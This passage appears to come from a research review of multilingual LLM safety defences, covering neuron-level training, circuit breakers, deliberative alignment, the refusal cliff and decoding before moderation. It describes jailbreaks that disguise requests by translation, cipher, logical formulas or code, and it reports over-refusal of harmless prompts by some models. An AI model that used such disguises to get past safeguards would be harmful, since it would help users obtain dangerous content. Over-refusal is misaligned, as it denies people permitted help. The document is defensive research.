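Zhang and colleagues looked at neurons in the attention parts of the network and found a smaller role for the shared ones. Disabling all the safety neurons raised Llama's attack success rate on AdvBench-x from 30.2% to 67.0%. Disabling only those shared with English raised it from 34.3% to 40.7%, in a slightly different set of languages. Most of the damage to Llama therefore came from disabling neurons that aren't shared. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the other languages have no defence of their own and rely strictly on the neurons they share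 with English.

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports only moderate overlap between the safety neurons of different languages in a Qwen vision-language model. High-resource languages had more safety neurons than other languages in layers 25 to 35, but not in the early layers. This fits the evidence that languages share the recognition of harm more than the later steps that lead to refusal.

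### Training the English chains

Miao and colleagues train all the neurons in the English chains, including the shared ones, and freeze everything else. They don't train the shared chains alone because they consider them too small to contain the whole refusal mechanism. The training data is harmful English requests with refusals, plus translations of both. Zhang and colleagues use the same approach with English safety neurons in attention.

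The table gives the average attack success rates that Miao and colleagues report across English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. MPO, a method designed for multilingual safety, did best among the methods that don't select neurons.

| Training method | Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | Llama-3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | Llama-3.1 8B, MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 12.3% | 24.4% | 34.9% |
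| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.9% | 11.2% | 10.6% | 25.0% |
| KTO | 3.3% | 11.8% | 8.8% | 21.3% |
| MPO | 2.2% | 7.4% | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues' neurons | 1.0% | 3.3% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| Miao and colleagues' chains | 0.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 4.6% |

The gains in weaker languages were large. Llama's rate in Swahili fell from 48.6% to 1.4% on AdvBench-x and from 37.8% to 5.7% on MultiJail. But the chains' advantage over individual neurons was small, about 11 answers out of 1,575 in Llama's MultiJail results.

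The comparison with ordinary methods is also less reliable than it looks. Both papers report identical Llama scores, to two decimal places, for KTO, MPO and several other methods in all four languages that both cover. But their scores for Llama before training differ widely, such as 40.1% and 72.9% in Bengali on AdvBench-x. Miao and colleagues probably reused the older scores for the ordinary methods and measured their own method under different conditions.

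General ability barely changed in Llama or Qwen. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts fell slightly in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. The choice of judge also adds uncertainty. GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 agreed on 97% of English answers but only 65% of Swahili ones, although both rated the trained models safer.

### Why English examples were not enough

In both groups' experiments, training the neurons that produce refusal on English alone always did worse than training on several languages, even though English might seem to be enough if languages share those neurons.

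| Study, model and test set | Before training | English data only | English and other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao, Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Miao, Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 12.3% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Miao, Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 22.8% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Miao, Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 15.2% | 23.4% | 8.3% |
| Zhang, Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 7.8% | 42.9% | 0.3% |
| Zhang, Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 10.9% | 23.5% | 1.6% |
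| Zhang, Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 15.6% | 12.2% | 1.1% |
| Zhang, Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 19.9% | 21.7% | 8.8% |
| Zhang, Llama-3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 30.2% | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Zhang, Llama-3.1 8B, MultiJail | 31.5% | 11.0% | 2.2% |

English-only training had inconsistent effects, making Gemma safer in one study and much less safe in the other. Miao and colleagues may have swapped Qwen's two starting rates, since their paper elsewhere gives them as 28.1% on MultiJail and 14.4% on AdvBench-x. If so, English-only training left Qwen's MultiJail rate roughly unchanged instead of raising it.

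Miao and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Let $L_{\text{other}}$ be the training loss for refusals in another language, which is lower when the model gives those refusals a higher probability. For a small training step, they estimate the change in this loss as

$$\Delta L_{\text{other}} \approx -\eta\left(g_{\text{other}} \cdot g_{\text{English}} + \alpha\,\lVert g_{\text{other}} \rVert^2\right)$$

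Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\alpha$ is the training weight on examples in the other language, and each $g$ is the gradient of one language's loss with respect to the parameters of the shared chains. The first term helps only if English examples change those parameters in a direction that also lowers the other language's loss. The second term can't be negative, so examples in the other language help even when English examples don't. With English data alone, $\alpha$ is zero and only the first term remains.

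The extra examples can protect languages they don't include. When Miao and colleagues left out one language at a time, Gemma's average MultiJail rate in the missing language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. In a similar test by Zhang and colleagues, Llama's rate in Bengali fell from at least 65% to about 15% or less. A few varied languages may be enough to make the training generalise, but neither study included a language as weak as Hausa or Twi.

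*One Anchor for All* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It selects neurons that respond to harm in both text and images and that English shares with at least one other language, then trains them using only English supervision. The results in the table suggest that this could be unreliable, unless requiring neurons to respond to images as well selects ones that generalise better.

### Locating a behaviour and changing it

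Disabling neurons shows which ones a model currently uses to refuse, but those aren't necessarily the best ones to train. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) raised this problem in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, an older language model.

To locate a fact, they added random noise to the name of its subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original hidden states a few layers at a time and measured how much the right answer recovered. To edit the fact, they changed the weights of one layer to make the model give a chosen false answer.

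Knowing where a fact was located barely helped predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, where this model is usually edited, the correlation between how much restoring the hidden states helped and how well edits worked was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding each fact's location raised this only to 94.8%. Edits worked almost equally well at every layer tested except the last, so a model can apparently learn a new answer in a different place from the old one.

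Replacing a fact is different from strengthening an existing behaviour such as refusal. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other kinds of edit, including amplifying a fact the model already knew. Where a fact seemed to be stored was related to the edit's success in only one of the four, and even there the choice of layer to edit predicted success far better.

They also criticise the common practice of testing whether researchers have found the right component by editing it and seeing if the behaviour changes. Even if it does, editing another component might also have worked. Miao and colleagues can partly answer this criticism, because they also trained random sets of neurons as large as the English chains. The table gives the resulting attack success rates on MultiJail.

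| Parameters trained | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 10.9% | 28.1% |
| Random neurons | 9.0% | 9.6% | 26.9% |
| English chains | 5.0% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| A small set of added weights | 5.9% | 2.5% | 24.9% |
| All parameters | 8.9% | 8.7% | 24.5% |

In Llama, training random neurons gave 85% of the improvement that came from training the chains, although disabling random neurons had almost no effect. Llama can therefore be made to refuse more by training neurons that it doesn't use to refuse, much as Hase and colleagues found for facts. The result also undermines Miao and colleagues' formula, which assumes that parameters outside a language's own chains barely affect its loss.

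The choice of neurons seems to matter much more in Gemma and Qwen, where random neurons gave only 16% and 6% of the improvement. But in Qwen, training all 7,050 safety neurons left the MultiJail rate at 23.7%, and training the 4,773 selected by co-activation left it at 23.5%, while training the full set of 5,038 neurons in chains lowered it to 8.3%. If the choice of neurons caused these differences, adding about 265 neurons would have to produce nearly all of the improvement, and adding another 2,000 would have to undo it. Chance differences between training runs are a simpler explanation.

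When Zhang and colleagues trained all of Qwen's parameters, the MultiJail rate fell to 9.3%, almost as low as the 8.8% they got by training selected neurons. Full training may therefore have failed in the other study more because of its settings, such as the learning rate, than because of the choice of parameters.

Selecting neurons may be more useful for limiting side effects. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training all of Gemma's parameters cut its MMLU score from 79.0% to 12.9%, while training selected neurons left it at 79.4%. Training a small set of added weights left it at 77.9%, so much of the benefit may come from changing few parameters, regardless of which ones. Targeting a component involved in refusal can still do damage. In Sarvam-30B, strengthening the late experts that produce its refusals garbled the model's text.

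### Training hidden states at preset layers

Some defences train hidden states without first searching for the parts of the network that produce refusals. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained Llama-3 8B at two preset layers, 10 and 20 of 32. They wanted to disrupt the hidden states that lead to a harmful answer, however the user had written the request, so some of their training examples contained a harmful answer without the request.

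For a hidden state $h_{\text{old}}$ in the original model and $h_{\text{new}}$ in the trained one, the method minimises

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{old}})\big) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{harmless}} = \lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

The first loss rotates the hidden states for harmful text until they are at right angles to the originals. The second keeps the hidden states for harmless text and existing refusals where they were. If the model then begins a harmful answer, the answer should break down, sometimes into incoherent text.

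Zou and colleagues tested the method on attacks it hadn't been trained against, including requests in six other languages. They translated the answers into English before judging them.

| Language | Llama-3 8B, before | Llama-3 8B, after | Mistral 7B, before | Mistral 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 24.8% | 3.3% | 50.7% | 7.4% |
| Italian | 26.6% | 3.7% | 50.7% | 6.6% |
| Ukrainian | 21.1% | 3.3% | 50.7% | 9.1% |
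| Thai | 22.4% | 2.9% | 31.2% | 12.8% |
| Zulu | 4.6% | 2.9% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| Guaraní | 16.2% | 5.0% | 14.5% | 4.1% |

The protection carried over well to new languages but less evenly to new kinds of harm. When Zou and colleagues trained on only one category, such as cybercrime, protection in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the trained one. One would expect this if the trained layers represent a text's subject more than its language.

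The low starting rates in Zulu and Guaraní probably reflect weak answers in those languages, not better safety. Circuit breakers also raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests from 2.2% to 6.2%. The researchers measured this only in English, so the effect in other languages is unknown.

In latent adversarial training, an algorithm searches for changes to a model's hidden states that would make the model comply with a harmful request, and the model learns to refuse despite them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* uses this method because ordinary fine-tuning tends to suppress unwanted abilities without removing them. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), the algorithm changes the early layers to push the later layers from refusal towards compliance on many harmful requests at once.

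This might help across languages, because translating a request also shifts its hidden states. But a search that starts from English requests may not reach the hidden states of requests in languages like Hausa or Twi, where Oppong and colleagues found little of the English refusal signal. The search could instead start from requests in several languages.

Safety can also be transferred between models without further training. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) replaced or blended parts of models fine-tuned for low-resource languages with parts of a model trained for safety in English. The resulting models gave fewer harmful answers on MultiJail and did about as well on general tests.

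### Whether defences work equally well across languages

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) compared two simpler defences across ten languages and six models in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* One prompts the model to check its own answer for harm, and the other uses a separate classifier to check the answer. Neither changes the model's hidden states through training, so the results don't directly test circuit breakers or neuron selection.

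On plain AdvBench requests, the self-check cut Qwen2.5 7B's rate of harmful answers in Swahili from 36.2% to about 4%, but raised the rate in English from 0.6% to about 9%. It was more effective in stronger models such as GPT-4o, which Atil and colleagues attribute to those models following instructions better. Languages with high rates before the self-check generally still had high rates afterwards, with a correlation of 0.88.

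The classifier was trained on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to plain requests. Its F1 scores reached 87–89 on answers to disguised requests, but only 68 on other models' answers to plain requests. A defence that carries over to new disguises may therefore not carry over to new models.

Atil and colleagues also found that disguising a request can reverse the ranking of languages by safety. English was the safest language overall for plain requests but the least safe for requests rewritten as logical formulas, while Telugu went from among the least safe to the safest. Atil and colleagues suggest that models understand formulas better in languages they know well, but haven't learned to refuse harmful requests in that form. Miao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested plain translations, so their low attack success rates may not hold when a user both translates and disguises a request.

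## Restating the request in plain words before judging it

Circuit breakers, neuron selection and LASA's classifier all depend on choosing layers or neurons. Having the model first restate the request in plain English may make that choice unnecessary. Even if the model decodes an enciphered request in a layer too late to start a refusal, as may have happened in Phi-4-mini, its lower layers can process the decoded words once the model has written them out.

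Restating the request places safety behaviour at a point in the text rather than at a layer of the network. The decoded words come after the request and before the answer, so the model can draw on them at every layer as it generates each later token. LASA also puts English text before the answer, but that text only reports the output of a classifier attached to one layer. A restatement lets the whole network process the request again, in the form that safety training covers best.

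The approach can still fail, because the model may restate the request wrongly, or restate it correctly and then answer it anyway.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the best-known version of this idea, which the company used for o1 and its other early reasoning models. Training starts from a model that has learned to reason and be helpful without any safety data. OpenAI adds the relevant part of its written safety policy to the model's instructions, and the model produces reasoning and answers that refer to the policy. A second model, also given the policy, filters the results.

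OpenAI then deletes the policy from the instructions and trains the model on what remains, so the model learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the second model rewards answers that follow the policy. People don't have to write or label any of the answers.

In ordinary safety training, developers use written rules only to decide which answers are good, and the model has to infer the rules from examples. If nearly all the examples are in plain English, a model can do well by refusing requests that look like those examples. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* found that direct refusal training made models rely on superficial shortcuts, and that training them to reason from guidelines made them more resistant to unfamiliar attacks.

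OpenAI illustrates the method with a request written in a simple cipher. The user wanted to take payments that the police couldn't trace, and told o1 not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message letter by letter and wrote out the question in English. It then wrote that the user's business might be legal but that evading the police was a problem under its policy, and it refused. o1 could write out the decoded message despite the user's instruction because its reasoning is separate from its answer.

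One example can't show how often this works. OpenAI also compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reported that o1 was better at both refusing disguised harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It says the method generalises strongly to safety scenarios unlike those in training. But the announcement gives no results by language or encoding, so it doesn't show how well a model trained for safety only on plain English would handle Swahili or a cipher. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the safety training from those of o1's greater reasoning ability.

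The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, adds that the test attacks were designed for models that don't reason about policy. Attacks aimed at the reasoning might work better.

Training a smaller model to copy a reasoning model's refusals doesn't seem to be enough to prevent jailbreaks. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three smaller open models on refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini, without the reasoning that led to them. Attack success rates on the MultiJail benchmark rose by up to 16.6 percentage points.

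### Reasoning in English about requests in other languages

Many reasoning models already think in English when a user writes in another language, which comes close to translating the request first. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question. But they sometimes mistranslated the question and made errors they would probably have avoided by reasoning in the original language.

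Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, tested whether better English reasoning would close the safety gap. They took MultiJail requests in six languages and replaced each model's reasoning with the reasoning it had produced for the English version. The model then answered in the original language with a correct English understanding of the request already in its context. They also counted how often safe reasoning led to a harmful answer when the reasoning was not replaced.

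| Language | Qwen3 8B, harmful answers: own reasoning → English version's | Qwen3 8B, safe reasoning but harmful answer | Gemma 4 12B, harmful answers: own reasoning → English version's | Gemma 4 12B, safe reasoning but harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 9.2% → 10.5% | 2.5% | 6.7% → 6.0% | 3.2% |
| Korean | 14.9% → 15.2% | 3.8% | 8.3% → 8.6% | 5.4% |
| Thai | 13.3% → 11.4% | 2.9% | 7.0% → 7.0% | 4.4% |
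| Afrikaans | 15.6% → 14.9% | 4.8% | 9.8% → 8.9% | 6.0% |
| Nepali | 27.6% → 27.9% | 6.7% | 7.6% → 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Bengali | 15.9% → 16.2% | 5.7% | 11.1% → 10.8% | 6.7% |

Replacing the reasoning made little difference across 1,890 requests, with Qwen giving one fewer harmful answer and Gemma eight fewer. Mistranslation in the reasoning therefore can't explain much of the gap in these two models. But the experiment doesn't show that reasoning is useless, because the models often reason in English anyway and the new reasoning may have been much like the old.

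In English, the models rarely reasoned safely and then gave a harmful answer (under 0.5% of requests for Qwen and 1.9% for Gemma). In the other six languages, such cases account for about 27% of Qwen's harmful answers and 58% of Gemma's, assuming both measurements cover the same answers. So most of Gemma's harmful answers in those languages came after safe reasoning that it didn't act on, while Qwen's reasoning was usually unsafe too.

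Zhang, Yu and colleagues suggest that the answer draws less on the reasoning when it is in a language with less training text. For each token of the answer, they measured how much of the attention output in the upper half of the network came from the reasoning:

$$R = \frac{\lVert o_{\text{reasoning}} \rVert^2}{\lVert o_{\text{all}} \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{gap} = R_{\text{English}} - R_{\text{other}}$$

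$o_{\text{reasoning}}$ is the part of the output that comes from reasoning tokens, and $o_{\text{all}}$ is the total. Models generally gave harmful answers more often in languages with a larger gap, and each model did so most often in the language with its largest gap. But $o_{\text{all}}$ includes the contribution of earlier answer tokens. The same sentence takes more tokens in Nepali than in English, so the reasoning's share could fall simply because the answer is longer.

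The proposed fix rewards a model when its reasoning and its answer fall into the same safety category, and updates only the neurons that seem to carry information from one to the other. A model could also earn this reward if its reasoning and answer were both unsafe. That doesn't seem to have been a serious problem, since attack success rates fell below those of competing methods, and the gains extended to languages left out of training.

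A small project suggests that the language of the reasoning matters during training. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for safety in five languages. Translating the reasoning in the training examples worked better than leaving it in English. BlueDot's interpretation is that a model may not apply safety reasoning it learned in one language when it has to reason in another. Larger models that always reason in English may not have this problem.

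Reasoning doesn't reliably remove differences between languages in large models either. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Ying and colleagues found that both DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, gave more harmful answers in English than in Chinese. The survey concludes that reasoning sometimes exposes the intention behind a disguised request, but that this isn't enough to say reasoning makes models safer.

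### The refusal cliff

Some reasoning models fail in a similar way even when the request is already in English. Yin, Leong and colleagues use the term "refusal cliff" for the sudden loss of the refusal signal at the tokens that mark the end of a model's reasoning. They measured this signal with a probe trained on 256 examples, some of them refusals of harmful requests and the rest normal answers to ordinary chat.

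In models with weak safety training, the signal plateaued before the cliff at about the same height as in safer models. It then fell more steeply in deeper layers. Models with better safety training, such as Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no cliff, and in some cases the signal rose as the reasoning ended.

The probe was trained on harmful requests that were refused and harmless ones that were answered, so the high plateau may represent detection of harm instead of an intention to refuse. A probe that responds to both harm and refusal could show a cliff wherever a model detects harm but still answers. On either reading, the model answered despite having detected the harm.

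When Yin, Leong and colleagues cut the models' reasoning short and made them answer, the cliff shrank and the models refused more often. More reasoning made these models less safe, whereas Mowshowitz notes that it made o1 somewhat safer. How a model has learned to use its reasoning seems to matter more than how much it writes.

The repair needed little data. The researchers scored about 40,000 safety training examples by how far the refusal signal fell between the plateau and the end of the reasoning, and kept the 700 with the largest falls. Training on these lowered the attack success rate on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 32.0% to 5.0% in one DeepSeek model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in another. Training on the whole set lowered it further, to 2.5% and 1.0%, but reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test by at least about twice as much.

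The small number of examples needed fits the idea that the models already recognised harm and only had to learn to act on that recognition. But the researchers compared their selection with two larger filtered sets, not with 700 random examples, so the small number may be weak evidence about the cliff.

Restating a request can therefore help the model recognise what is being asked without changing whether that recognition leads to a refusal. Once a request in cipher has been put into English, the model will refuse it only if it would have refused the English version. A faithful restatement of a past-tense request is still in the past tense, so the model would also have to work out what the answer would enable someone to do.

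Requests written as program code are a more promising case for restating, though none of these experiments tested it. In Llama, part of the missing harm signal returned once the model began to answer. If the model first described the code request in plain words, that signal might appear before it starts to comply. Restating might also help with emoji requests that need several steps of inference.

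### Putting the reasoning back into the network

Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *More Thinking, Less Talking*, accept that written reasoning makes models much more robust, but warn that it can also leak harmful information and show an attacker how the model decides. They propose training the benefits of the reasoning into the model's parameters, so that the model doesn't have to write it out.

Skipping the written restatement may lose very little for plain English requests. For a cipher, it would bring back the problem of depth, because the lower layers could no longer read the decoded words as tokens. The network would have to decode the request, recognise the harm and start a refusal in a single pass through its layers. Hiding the reasoning from users, as in OpenAI's example, removes some of the exposure while keeping the decoded text.

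### Decoding before a moderation model reads the request

A developer can also restate the request outside the model. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts a decoding step in front of Llama Guard 3. Ordinary software reverses a common text encoding, and a language detector sends Zulu text to Google Translate. For anything else, the program tries each cipher in a family of simple letter ciphers and keeps the result if it reads as English.

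The system was tested on 1,879 harmful prompts, each disguised in ten ways. Llama Guard caught 57.65% of the disguised prompts on its own and 76.23% with the decoding step. Only three of the ten disguises used a form that the step can decode. If the catch rate on the other seven stayed the same, the step raised the rate on those three by about 62 percentage points on average. This is a large gain for a step that requires no training or access to a network's internals.

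The researchers also fine-tuned Llama Guard on 940 disguised prompts. Fine-tuning without decoding reached 92.31%, and the two together reached 94.05%, so decoding added little once the moderation model had seen examples of the same disguises. The comparison favours fine-tuning, because the test used the same ten disguises. The full system's results on the three encoded forms were:

| Form of the request | Llama Guard alone | Full system |
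|---|---|---|
| Text encoding | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Letter cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

Zulu gained the least and ended lowest. Translation loses some of the meaning, whereas software can reverse an encoding exactly. Requests composed in Zulu may do even worse, because the test prompts were translated from English, which probably makes them easier to translate back.

### Translating before moderation

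*CREST* notes that existing multilingual safeguards often translate requests into English first. This lets a developer reuse an English moderation model, but a mistranslation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, as happened with MultiJail's prompt about hot-wiring a car.

*CultureGuard* (2025) describes a check for such errors in training data. After translating an English example, the researchers translated it back and used a moderation model to see whether the safety label had changed. The moderation model doesn't have to work in the other language, but the check requires the English original, which doesn't exist for a live request written in Zulu. The check could also miss a mistake that the second translation undoes.

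The alternative is a moderation model that reads other languages directly. *SingGuard* (2026) presents one that can reason before giving a verdict. Its 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 89.4 on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages, and about 88 on PolyGuardPrompts, a set of parallel prompts. Several other models did much worse on RTP-LX. One version of Qwen3Guard, for instance, scored 84.1 on PolyGuardPrompts but only 52.0 on RTP-LX. According to *SingGuard*, such models often fail by missing unsafe prompts in languages other than English.

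Moderating a request in its original language avoids translation mistakes, but the result again depends on how well the moderation model works in each language. A fair comparison would run one moderation model on the same requests in the original language and in translation, and count both missed harm and false alarms.

### Time, unknown encodings and false refusals

Decoding outside the model adds little time. Yang, Fu and colleagues measured a median of 370.7 milliseconds per prompt for the full system, 37.7 milliseconds (11%) more than without the decoding step. Nearly all the extra time went on trying the letter ciphers. The Zulu step appears to take half a millisecond, but that figure is a median and only about one prompt in twelve was in Zulu, so it probably leaves out Google Translate's response time. Decoding by reasoning inside the model is likely to be slower, because a model that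 decodes a message letter by letter has to run the whole network for every token it writes.

In return, reasoning covers more forms than a fixed decoder, which misses any encoding its developer didn't anticipate. DecipherGuard's language step, for example, would pass a Swahili request through untranslated. A reasoning model can try to decode whatever it receives. Its ability to restate requests grows along with its ability to answer them, whereas the developer of an outside decoder has to keep extending it as the model becomes able to handle new forms.

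False alarms are harder to compare. DecipherGuard's developers combine the share of attacks caught with the false-alarm rate in a single score:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{share caught} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}$$

The full system scored 96.44%. If the share it caught was the 94.05% reported for disguised prompts, its false-alarm rate was about 1.1%. The same calculation gives about 0.1% for Llama Guard with decoding alone, so the false alarms seem to come from the fine-tuning. But the harmless prompts were all in English, from Alpaca, so they don't show how often the system would flag a harmless question in Zulu or harmless encoded data pasted in by a programmer.

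Reasoning models vary widely in how many harmless requests they refuse. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested models on harmful prompts and harmless counterparts in several languages. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b was among those that refused most strongly, but it also refused 32–45% of the harmless counterparts. More permissive models were easier to attack outside English. Only a few models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on HarmBench, avoided both problems.
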